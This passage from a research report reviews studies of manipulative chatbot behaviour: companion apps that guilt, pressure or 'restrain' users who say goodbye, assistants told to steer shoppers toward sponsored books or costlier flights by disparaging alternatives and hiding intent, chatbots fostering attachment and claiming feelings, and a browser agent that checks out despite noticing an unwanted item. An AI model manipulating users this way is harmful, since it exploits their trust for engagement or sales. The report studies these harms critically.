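The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, partly because people warmed to the reserved versions. A company that chooses its chatbot's manner by asking people which reply they prefer in a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy the friendly one after a month. Attachment, however, grew over time. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions, even though people felt less understood as time went on.

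Sadness rose mostly in the final week, which makes the rise harder to interpret. Participants were about to lose access for good, and people may be sad when any pleasant routine ends. Over 93% said they had enjoyed taking part. The difference between the friendly and reserved versions is stronger evidence of attachment than the rise over time, because the study ended the same way for everyone.

To measure behaviour as well, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. The pay was fixed, so those who accepted gave up their time for no extra money. About 44% accepted, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. People were no more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions as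 a whole than to reserved ones, because they were also fairly likely to say goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. Some people may have accepted out of politeness or curiosity, so the goodbye test measures something related to attachment, but not attachment alone.

For individual users, the researchers compared the direction in which liking and sadness moved over the month.

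| Liking the AI | Sadness at the week's end | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |

The 23% of participants who liked the AI less but missed it more fit the researchers' idea of early dependence. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a friendly version than among those who used a reserved one. The difference was about 9 points between people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version and those who discussed politics with a reserved one.

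Calling this dependence may be premature. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose by one point each counts the same as someone in serious distress. Since the average rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, part of the 23% could be people who had grown a little bored and were sorry to see the study end.

### The dose that produced most attachment

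A moderate dose of friendliness (λ = 0.5) produced the highest engagement, attachment, sense of friendship and desire for future AI companionship. All of these were lower at λ = 1. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. People may accept a chatbot that jokes and asks after their family, but be put off by one that describes its own childhood.

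To place ordinary chatbots on this scale, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores for relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, just over halfway from the unsteered Llama to the dose that produced the most attachment. This estimate depends on one model's scoring of 100 test messages, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the comparison suggests that the doses in the trial weren't extreme compared with products people were already using.

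Before the trial, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT instead of an app designed for the purpose.

Memory had little effect. People easily noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but being remembered didn't make them like the chatbot more or feel sadder when the week ended. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by about 3 points, compared with 14.5 for a friendly manner. This agrees with the finding by Yazan and colleagues that using a person's background didn't raise trust. Friendly versions without a memory also seemed to remember more than reserved ones, which suggests that people may mistake a chatbot's warmth for knowledge of them.

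### No lasting benefit

The friendly versions improved neither emotional nor social health over the month, although advocates hope that AI companions will make people happier or less lonely. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out anything but a tiny effect. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a friendly version, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this boost also shrank over the month.

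People who talked about their feelings finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, a difference in the same direction as the French result. This doesn't show that emotional conversations did harm, because the emotional group was no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the political group was better off. Perhaps debating policy every day does people some good that talking about their problems doesn't, but this is one of the weaker comparisons between the two studies.

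The trial gives only an average effect for 2,028 adults from the general public. Kirk and colleagues note that reports of users in mental health crises suggest a worse outcome for vulnerable people, which a small average effect could easily hide.

### Channel and manner compared

| Feature | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Five levels of relationship-seeking |
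| System | ChatGPT | Llama 3.1 with a steering vector |
| People | 981 | 2,028 for a month, 1,506 for one conversation |
| Effect on attachment or dependence | None significant | Higher with friendlier versions, highest at a moderate dose |
| Effect on wellbeing or loneliness | None significant | None significant |

The way a chatbot talks may well matter more for attachment than whether it talks aloud, as the two trials seem to suggest, but they can't establish this. Kirk and colleagues compared friendly versions with deliberately cold ones, which widens the gap between them, while no group in Fang and colleagues' trial had a chatbot designed to keep its distance. The trials also used different models and questionnaires.

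Sample size could also explain part of the contrast. If people's answers to the sadness question have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the 6-point gap between the friendly and reserved versions is 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with 327 people per group would miss an effect of that size about a quarter of the time, and more often once researchers correct for testing several outcomes. The trials match most closely where Fang and colleagues compared an engaging voice with a neutral one, since the engaging voice changed the chatbot's manner as well as its sound. They found no significant effect, which is mild evidence that a livelier delivery alone is not enough to make people dependent in a month.

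An experiment with friendly and reserved versions of a chatbot in both text and speech could show whether a voice strengthens the effect of a friendly manner. A friendly chatbot that speaks is closer to a companion app than anything either team tested.

### From attachment to influence

Kirk and colleagues collected data on whether attached users are easier to influence. Each week, participants talked with their chatbot about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, whether to continue with the study, and a moral dilemma. The discussions about continuing are the closest the trial comes to the tactics some companion apps use when a user tries to leave. The researchers set aside the results of all three discussions for a separate paper.

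The published results include one change of belief. After a month with a friendly version, people were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious or have feelings, although most still thought they are not. In the study with a single conversation, there was no such effect a month later. Nobody set out to persuade people of this, but the friendly versions expressed emotions and claimed experiences, so people may have given some weight to what they heard over 20 sessions. Repeated testimony like this could influence even someone who felt no attachment.

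The donation results will have the same problem. The steering vector seems to make the model both friendlier and more agreeable, so larger gifts from people with the friendly version wouldn't show that attachment was the cause. The researchers would also need to find that, among people using the same version, those who grew more attached gave more. Even then, the reason might be that generous people form attachments more quickly.

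## Companion apps when the user says goodbye

A companion app simulates a friend or partner in continuing conversation. Well-known examples are Replika, which gives each user one customisable character, and Character.AI, which offers a large choice of characters. Sessions in some of these apps last as long as video game sessions, but many users eventually stop using them. The companies therefore have a strong interest in the moment when a user tries to leave.

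### Why a typed goodbye is an opening

A user who types "I'm heading off now" to a companion app announces the departure while still there to read the reply. A website gets almost no warning when someone closes the page. It may guess from the movement of the cursor and show a last-second offer, but the visitor can close that too without feeling rude. Saying goodbye also begins an exchange that normally takes two people. The sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks showed in 1973 that people end a conversation jointly, over several turns. A user who says goodbye will therefore often wait for an answer, and the exchange is unfinished if that answer isn't a goodbye.

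Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp did the main research on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) calls this moment "commercially exploitable". Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about 11% to 20% of users said goodbye explicitly, depending on the data set. The researchers have also given a figure of nearly a quarter of users across three apps. On some apps, people said goodbye more than half the time after longer conversations. Most users therefore leave without saying goodbye, and apps can exploit the moment mainly with the people who have talked longest.

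### An audit of 1,200 farewells

The Harvard team held 200 short conversations on each of six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. After the chatbot's fourth reply, they sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers then judged whether the chatbot's answer was emotionally manipulative. They agreed almost every time and sorted the manipulative answers into six tactics.

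| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out: a reason to stay a little longer | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
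| Restraint: the user may not go | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Different versions of the study give different figures for how common manipulative replies were. The latest detailed version gives 37.4%, although its discussion still says nearly half in one sentence. De Freitas's April 2026 summary says "over one-third", which fits the lower figure. The 37.4% represents 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app that produced no manipulative replies. With Flourish included, the share is 31%.

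The rate varied widely by app, from 59% on PolyBuzz and 57% on Talkie to 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The team stresses that the tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship.

The audit's method could inflate the figures for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, where the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random from the screen. Some of those characters may be jealous lovers or kidnappers in a romance, and a grabbed arm is part of the story their fans chose. The two highest rates therefore partly reflect which characters were popular. This doesn't apply to Replika's 31%, because the team made a new companion for each conversation there.

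### What people did after the reply

To test whether the tactics work, the team built its own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then chose and sent one of three prewritten farewells. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. The experiment left out the rare tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then stop or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

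In a separate experiment on the potential harm to the company, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
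| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The study's main figure, up to 14 times more engagement, comes from the second row. People who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say sent 3.4 more messages than the neutral group, over 14 times the neutral group's 0.23. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone replies to a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic kept people in the app about 80 seconds longer.

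Some of that gain may have little to do with manipulation. In ordinary conversation, "I want to say one more thing" requires an answer, while replying to "Goodbye and take care" would be slightly odd. A stricter comparison would have used a friendly question, such as whether the user would like to pick up the same subject tomorrow. If that had also kept people for a minute, politeness would explain part of the effect.

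Participants rated how much anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feeling. Curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line on time spent, messages sent and words written. With every tactic, anger accounted for part of the increase in messages and words but not in time, which suggests that angry participants replied quickly. Enjoyment and guilt did not account for any of the effects. The researchers note that guilt may need a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes.

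Message lengths fit this account. People answering the fear-of-missing-out line wrote about five words per message, typically to ask what Jessie wanted to say. People whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" wrote about ten, and some asked whether Jessie was threatening them. But participants rated their feelings only after the chat ended, so whatever happened in those extra minutes could have affected their answers.

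The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people answered politely, including many who had just received an emotional plea. One reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". These people kept talking to finish the goodbye, not because they were enjoying themselves or had changed their minds about leaving.

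A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out line with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The line worked equally well after both. But both chats were far shorter than months of talking with the same character, and a plea not to leave could affect an attached user, like some of those in Kirk and colleagues' trial, far more than it affected these participants.

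### The cost of clinging

People wanted to quit most after replies that sounded needy or controlling. When the chatbot pleaded or refused to let the user go, the wish to quit was 24 to 28 points higher than after a neutral reply. People were also much more inclined to warn others about the app, and somewhat more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The team added this experiment partly because participants in the first one had complained on Reddit that Jessie was clingy and possessive.

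Fear of missing out was the most effective tactic for keeping people in the chat, and it left their wish to quit the app no higher than a neutral goodbye did. In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. But participants in his own study rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the manipulation without minding it enough to leave.

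These results alone would give a company reason to drop the pleading and keep the teasers, but people in the cost experiment judged a single exchange with an app they had never used. Teasers that lead to nothing much could well become annoying if they came every evening for a month, and people who love their companion might forgive a plea that strangers find creepy.

De Freitas reports that curiosity did less to keep people in the conversation when they perceived an intent to manipulate. This is one sign of a defence, and it is what the theory of persuasion knowledge predicts.

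### Five apps inspected screen by screen

A chatbot's parting words are only one way an app can keep a user. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined everything else that a new customer would see. They started with more than 130 apps, including those found by searching Google's Irish and British app stores in November 2025, and chose the five most-used ones that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

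One researcher recorded the screen while following the same script in each app: sign up, try every feature available before payment, subscribe, use the paid features and cancel. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the later stages and then compared their annotations.

They looked for dark patterns, human-like cues, stereotypes, erotic content and technical faults. They split dark patterns into those that distort information, such as hiding a price until the user has tried a feature, and those that distort choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. The table leaves out technical faults and 89 dark patterns that fitted neither group.

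| App | Dark patterns in information | Dark patterns in choices | Human-like cues | Stereotypes and erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 | 2 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 | 33 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 | 13 |

All five apps had many dark patterns, most of which served to sell subscriptions or bring users back. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it saw the prices. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad each time the user opened a chat and suggested similar characters each time the user closed one. These suggestions serve the same purpose as a manipulative farewell, but they appear even when the user doesn't say goodbye.

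The most common human-like cue suggested that the character had feelings, desires or other inner states. Replika's characters keep a "diary" of what they did and thought while the user was away. Some of the apps also turned the relationship into a game, with levels that unlock more "intimacy". One of the stereotypes was in Paradot's pricing, which charged more for white skin tones than for any others. Linky accounted for three-quarters of the erotic content, most of it sexualised images of women, though the researchers had registered as a man looking for a woman.

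Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Linky's character asked why they would do that, and Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel. Nomi's answered, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. HiWaifu's made the user feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of a blank face. One message from each of five apps is little evidence of how often such replies occur, but the replies are consistent with the Harvard audit, which didn't test Nomi.

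The counts are a poor basis for ranking the apps because an app with more screens gives annotators more to find, and a diary that implies an inner life counts as much as a passing phrase. Annotators disagreed on about 12% of the dark patterns in the open-ended group, often because they couldn't decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The audit also didn't measure whether any of the features changed what users did.

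### A catalogue of 37 patterns

In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, tried to list every dark pattern that a chatbot could have. They collected patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games and social media, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. Their list has 37 patterns in five groups.

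| Group | Practices it covers |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Collecting or keeping more information than users realise, or making it hard to delete |
| Informationally misleading design | Misrepresenting what the chatbot is, can do or knows |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Prolonging conversations beyond what the user intended |
| False social and emotional connection | Simulating feelings or vulnerability in ways that encourage attachment |
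| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Pressured selling, teasers and advertising that users may not recognise |

The catalogue covers general assistants as well as companion apps. When the researchers told Meta's assistant they had a secret, it promised not to tell anyone, although company staff may be able to read such chats. Manipulative farewells fit several of the catalogue's groups at once, because a plea not to leave simulates a feeling, misrepresents what the chatbot is and prolongs the conversation.

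Some examples are less convincing. When Joshi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture for a room in a feng shui style, both asked for the room's dimensions and layout. They classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", a pattern in which a service gets people to share more than they intended. But nobody can arrange furniture well without knowing the size of the room. The researchers acknowledge that such questions can be helpful, but worry about persistent ones. The example shows how hard it is to identify a dark pattern from one reply, and why we can't tell from a catalogue how common its patterns are.

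### Knowing that it is a machine

Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can work on people who know full well that they are talking to an AI system. Luria tells Karpas that almost all users know this, and that knowing it "doesn't change how our brain works in response". Karpas compares companion apps to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive.

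The Harvard experiments support Reeves and Nass's theory as it applies to saying goodbye. All the participants knew that Jessie was an AI companion, but the manipulative replies still kept them in the chat, and many answered with the tact they would show a person.

Knowing that they were talking to an AI may have helped people leave, but the experiments can't measure this because nobody in them believed that Jessie was human. A human friend who said "Please don't leave, I need you!" might have kept people much longer. The experiments do show that this knowledge isn't enough protection. That matters because, according to Karpas, most American bills on chatbot safety rely on reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Recognising the manipulation seems to help more, judging by De Freitas's finding on curiosity.

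### General assistants

Most people who chat with AI use a general assistant, which has no character for the user to abandon. The Harvard audit didn't include any general assistants, but two benchmarks (standard sets of tests for comparing models) give indirect evidence about them.

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern and sent them to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Three language models judged the 9,240 replies. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of replies overall, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

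One of the six categories, "user retention", averaged 77%. It covers replies meant to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It has nothing to do with goodbyes, so the figure doesn't show that ordinary assistants try harder than companion apps to keep users from leaving. Because the prompts invited such replies, 77% measures how easily the models went along with an invitation, not how often they do this unprompted. Kran and colleagues tested 14 models, all now old, without the private instructions that companies add to their products, and sent a single message each time.

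*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in conversations of up to six turns. The benchmark has 809 measures of whether a model did something good for users or avoided something bad. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, either a teenager or an adult, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results.

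Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the beneficial behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful one 53.1% of the time. They did worst on psychological harms, such as excessive flattery or making a decision for the user, which they avoided in only 44.6% of conversations. They also encouraged dependence more often when the user was a teenager. In some conversations, a model compared its own support with what people could offer, which is closer to how a companion app behaves than most makers of assistants would want.

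These figures come from conversations in which a simulated user had a hidden goal of making the model fail and changed tactics when one didn't work. Experts who read a sample of 86 conversations rated the pressure on the model as significant or extreme in 71% of them. The pressure may matter less than those ratings suggest, though. In a small check with three models, removing the instructions to push for a failure lowered the failure rate only from 39.8% to 35.9%, a difference that could be chance.

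The judge is a less reliable part of the benchmark. Given the same conversation three times, it reached the same verdict each time in 82.5% of cases, and most of the outside experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That is good enough to show that such behaviour is common in these tests, but not to distinguish between two models with similar scores. Since no real users took part, the benchmark can't show that anyone came to depend on a model.

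Neither benchmark was designed to test what happens when a user leaves. The obvious next step is to send the Harvard team's farewells to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and sort the replies in the same way. Many pleas to stay would be surprising, since a general assistant has no romantic relationship with the user to maintain, but offers of one more useful thing are common. In 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, Luria compared the follow-up action that chatbots now suggest after each prompt to social media's infinite scroll. Such an offer resembles the fear-of-missing-out line, the most effective of the tactics, except that it may be worth accepting.

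### Whether anyone meant it

Nobody has shown that a companion company set out to manipulate people who were saying goodbye. The Harvard team found the replies but couldn't determine what caused them. A company might have instructed its model to keep users talking, or trained it on the longest conversations. The model might also have picked up the behavior from romance novels in its training data, without the company doing either. The researchers say it is also unclear whether designers know how common the replies are.

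The differences between apps are the best circumstantial evidence that design choices affect how companions respond to a goodbye. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, and Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that such contrasts point to design choices, even when no designer chose a particular sentence. But apps also differ in their models and characters, so a difference in their replies doesn't establish a motive. Kran and colleagues go too far when they conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, because testing a model's replies can't show what its developers intended.

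Fixed text in an interface is better evidence of a company's intent than generated text, because the company controls the exact words. According to 404 Media, an app called Cute AI asked users who were leaving to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The wording of that second button seems deliberate, whereas a model could generate a similar phrase by accident.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and it added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests taking a break. Joshi and colleagues object to the design of the pop-up, which has a prominent black button marked "keep chatting" and a fainter option marked "This was helpful". The fainter option closes the conversation, but its label doesn't say so. The makers of the five companion apps state their position mostly in their terms of service, and Rauh and colleagues found that all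 five sets of terms contain clauses implying that users alone are responsible for what the model writes and for their own safety.

Rauh and colleagues use a definition of dark patterns that doesn't depend on intent. On Klenk's account, a farewell that a company kept because it lengthened sessions would be manipulative, even if no employee had read it. Determining whether a company kept a farewell for that reason would require seeing its instructions to its models and its records of tests on users.

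## Assistants that recommend products and buy them

A companion app makes money when people keep using it, while a shopping assistant can make money when they buy from a particular seller. A sponsor's interests can therefore influence the assistant's answer when a user asks for advice.

On a search results page, shoppers can scroll past an advertisement, block it with software or compare its price with others on the page, although many have trouble telling advertisements from ordinary results. In a chat, the assistant picks which products to mention and describes them in its own words. Someone who asks for a light tent might get a favorable paragraph about one tent and half a sentence about another, without being able to see which tents the assistant left out. ProMarket, an economics site, describes an experiment in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend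 more without getting better products.

### Choosing an e-book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how far a sponsored assistant can steer shoppers. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, on the understanding that they would receive it. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better or worse than the rest on average, and someone choosing blindly would pick one 20% of the time.

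The experiment had five groups of about 400 people. One group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. The other four chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and showed its recommendations in a row that people could swipe through. For one chat group, the assistant put sponsored books first but kept the catalogue's neutral descriptions. For the other three, it was told to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three also got a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. For another, the assistant was also told to hide its intent.

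When a person named books as promoted, their detection score in the table is the share of those books that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat that persuades, with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
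| Chat that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chats that tried to persuade people to choose sponsored books more than doubled the share who chose one, compared with chats that only put those books first. If persuasion did not move anyone from a sponsored book to an unsponsored one, it led nearly half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to pick a sponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

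Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. The 4.4-point gap between the first two groups was not significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out an advantage of up to about 10 points. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models' persuasiveness matters much more than the conversational format. But the search page also used neutral descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show what effect slanted ones would have had there. Showing the assistant's sales pitches on a results page would help separate the effect of the format from that of the writing.

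Only 22.3% of people in the openly persuasive chat said they had noticed any bias, compared with 14.6% when the assistant hid its intent. Even these figures may overstate how many people detected the bias. Judging by the detection scores, about 12% of people who used the search page also reported bias, and most of them named the wrong books. The assistant that hid its intent therefore raised only slightly more suspicion than a list of search results.

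The label reduced sponsored choices by a statistically insignificant 5.7 points. The standard errors are consistent with effects from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so the label may have helped a little. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable. The low detection score in the labelled group is hard to interpret, because people who saw the label may have regarded the promotion as ordinary advertising and answered that there was no bias.

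### Did people want the book?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign that the assistant had convinced people, since those who had merely given in should have been more likely to take the money. But about two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Many probably didn't care much which book they got, which would have made them easy to steer.

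The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or about one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3.2 points in the other chat group and hardly changed among people who had used search. People seem to resent steering by a chatbot more than steering by a list, even when the list did much the same thing.

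The experiment provides little evidence about expensive purchases. The books were free to participants, each person shopped once, and everyone had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. A real advertiser could also promote products that suit the shopper, which might make persuasion easier. Horta Ribeiro had won a research grant from eBay, but the team used none of the money for this study.

### Talking down the alternatives

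The assistants steered people partly by describing unsponsored books less favorably. Salvi and colleagues used language models to label the persuasive techniques in each description. In the openly persuasive chat, the assistant attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. It also praised sponsored books far more and linked them more often to the person's tastes. Clearly false claims were rare.

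Caveats about the alternatives had the strongest correlation with choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions and then appeals to personal taste. The model chose its own techniques in each conversation, so these correlations don't establish cause. Praise might have mattered too, but nearly every conversation included it, so its effect was hard to measure. The version that hid its intent described unsponsored books more fully and steered fewer people, which offers some further support for these links.

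This technique depends on the interface, because an assistant can divide its words among products as it likes, while a results page usually gives each product the same few lines. The persuaders in the donation and petition experiments had no rival products to criticize. On Klenk's account, the caveats would count as manipulative, because the assistant's instructions made it warn people about books because they were unsponsored, regardless of their faults.

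### When the sponsored product costs more

Choosing a sponsored e-book cost participants nothing, but sponsors may also want to sell overpriced products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants for a site with airline sponsors. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. A simulated user asked for a flight to Mumbai. The options were a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

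When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the problem almost disappeared, with the rates falling to 1% and 0%. The table brings back the side-by-side view that chat removes, and it is hard to recommend a flight at twice the price beneath both prices. But there were only two flights, so the model had no choice about which to include. An assistant choosing from thousands of products could leave out the best rival. Shoppers also have to suspect a problem before they ask for a table.

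A table also helps little when the product itself is harmful. When told to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models mentioned them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search, so they may include a few replies that advised against borrowing.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

The leading assistants have so far mostly kept advertisements separate from their answers. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By 31 August, it reported advertising in more than 40 countries and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

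OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* gives the current rules. Advertisements appear below a reply, labelled and visibly separated from it. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The system chooses advertisements based on the conversation, the advertisers' bids and, if the user allows it, past chats and memory. Advertisers do not see the chats. OpenAI does not show advertisements to users it identifies as under 18, or beside conversations about health or politics. People on the Free plan can remove advertisements by accepting lower usage limits.

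OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that, by default, the model has no access to them. Outsiders could test for such influence by sending the same questions from accounts with and without advertising. In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but it did not publish the figures.

If the separation works as described, these advertisements resemble the e-book chat that only put sponsored books first, which had a small effect. Other companies set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Google places advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages. Perplexity, an AI search company, says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

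OpenAI moved closer to the persuasive version on 16 September 2026, when its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks an advertisement can chat with an agent that represents the business and ask, for example, whether a dining table will fit a room. Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* reports that the furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part and that the chat opens inside ChatGPT. According to Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026), OpenAI labels these chats clearly and keeps them separate from the user's original conversation.

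A Sponsored Agent is labeled and has an incentive to sell, like the assistant in the fourth row of the e-book table. That assistant still led 55.5% of people to a sponsored book. But people who use a Sponsored Agent have chosen to talk to a seller, which should make them more cautious. They may also have seen ChatGPT's independent answer first, while the e-book shoppers got no independent answer.

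### Agents on misleading websites

Some assistants can also fill a basket and check out for the user by reading the screen, clicking and typing. This exposes them to dark patterns that web designers made for people. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites modelled on services such as Amazon and Instagram, each with one dark pattern. They tested OpenAI's Operator, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and four general models connected to a browser: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

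All six agents withstood social pressure such as countdown timers, claims of scarcity and buttons that shame the user for declining. This seems to have been mostly luck, because they tended to pick the first or cheapest acceptable option and rarely mentioned the manipulation in their reasoning.

The assistants did worse when avoiding the trap took an extra step. All four general models left a pre-ticked consent box as it was, and all four failed to remove an extra item that a site had added to the basket. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate item but checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards finishing the task, but they relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it really decided.

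Operator fell for none of the 16. It avoided 11 on its own and stopped to ask the user in the other five, because OpenAI had set it to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Claude Computer Use stopped to ask in four and fell for two.

To compare agents with people, Tang and colleagues had 22 adults do eight of the tasks alone and supervise a recording of Operator doing the other eight. The table shows how often they avoided the dark pattern in some of the tasks.

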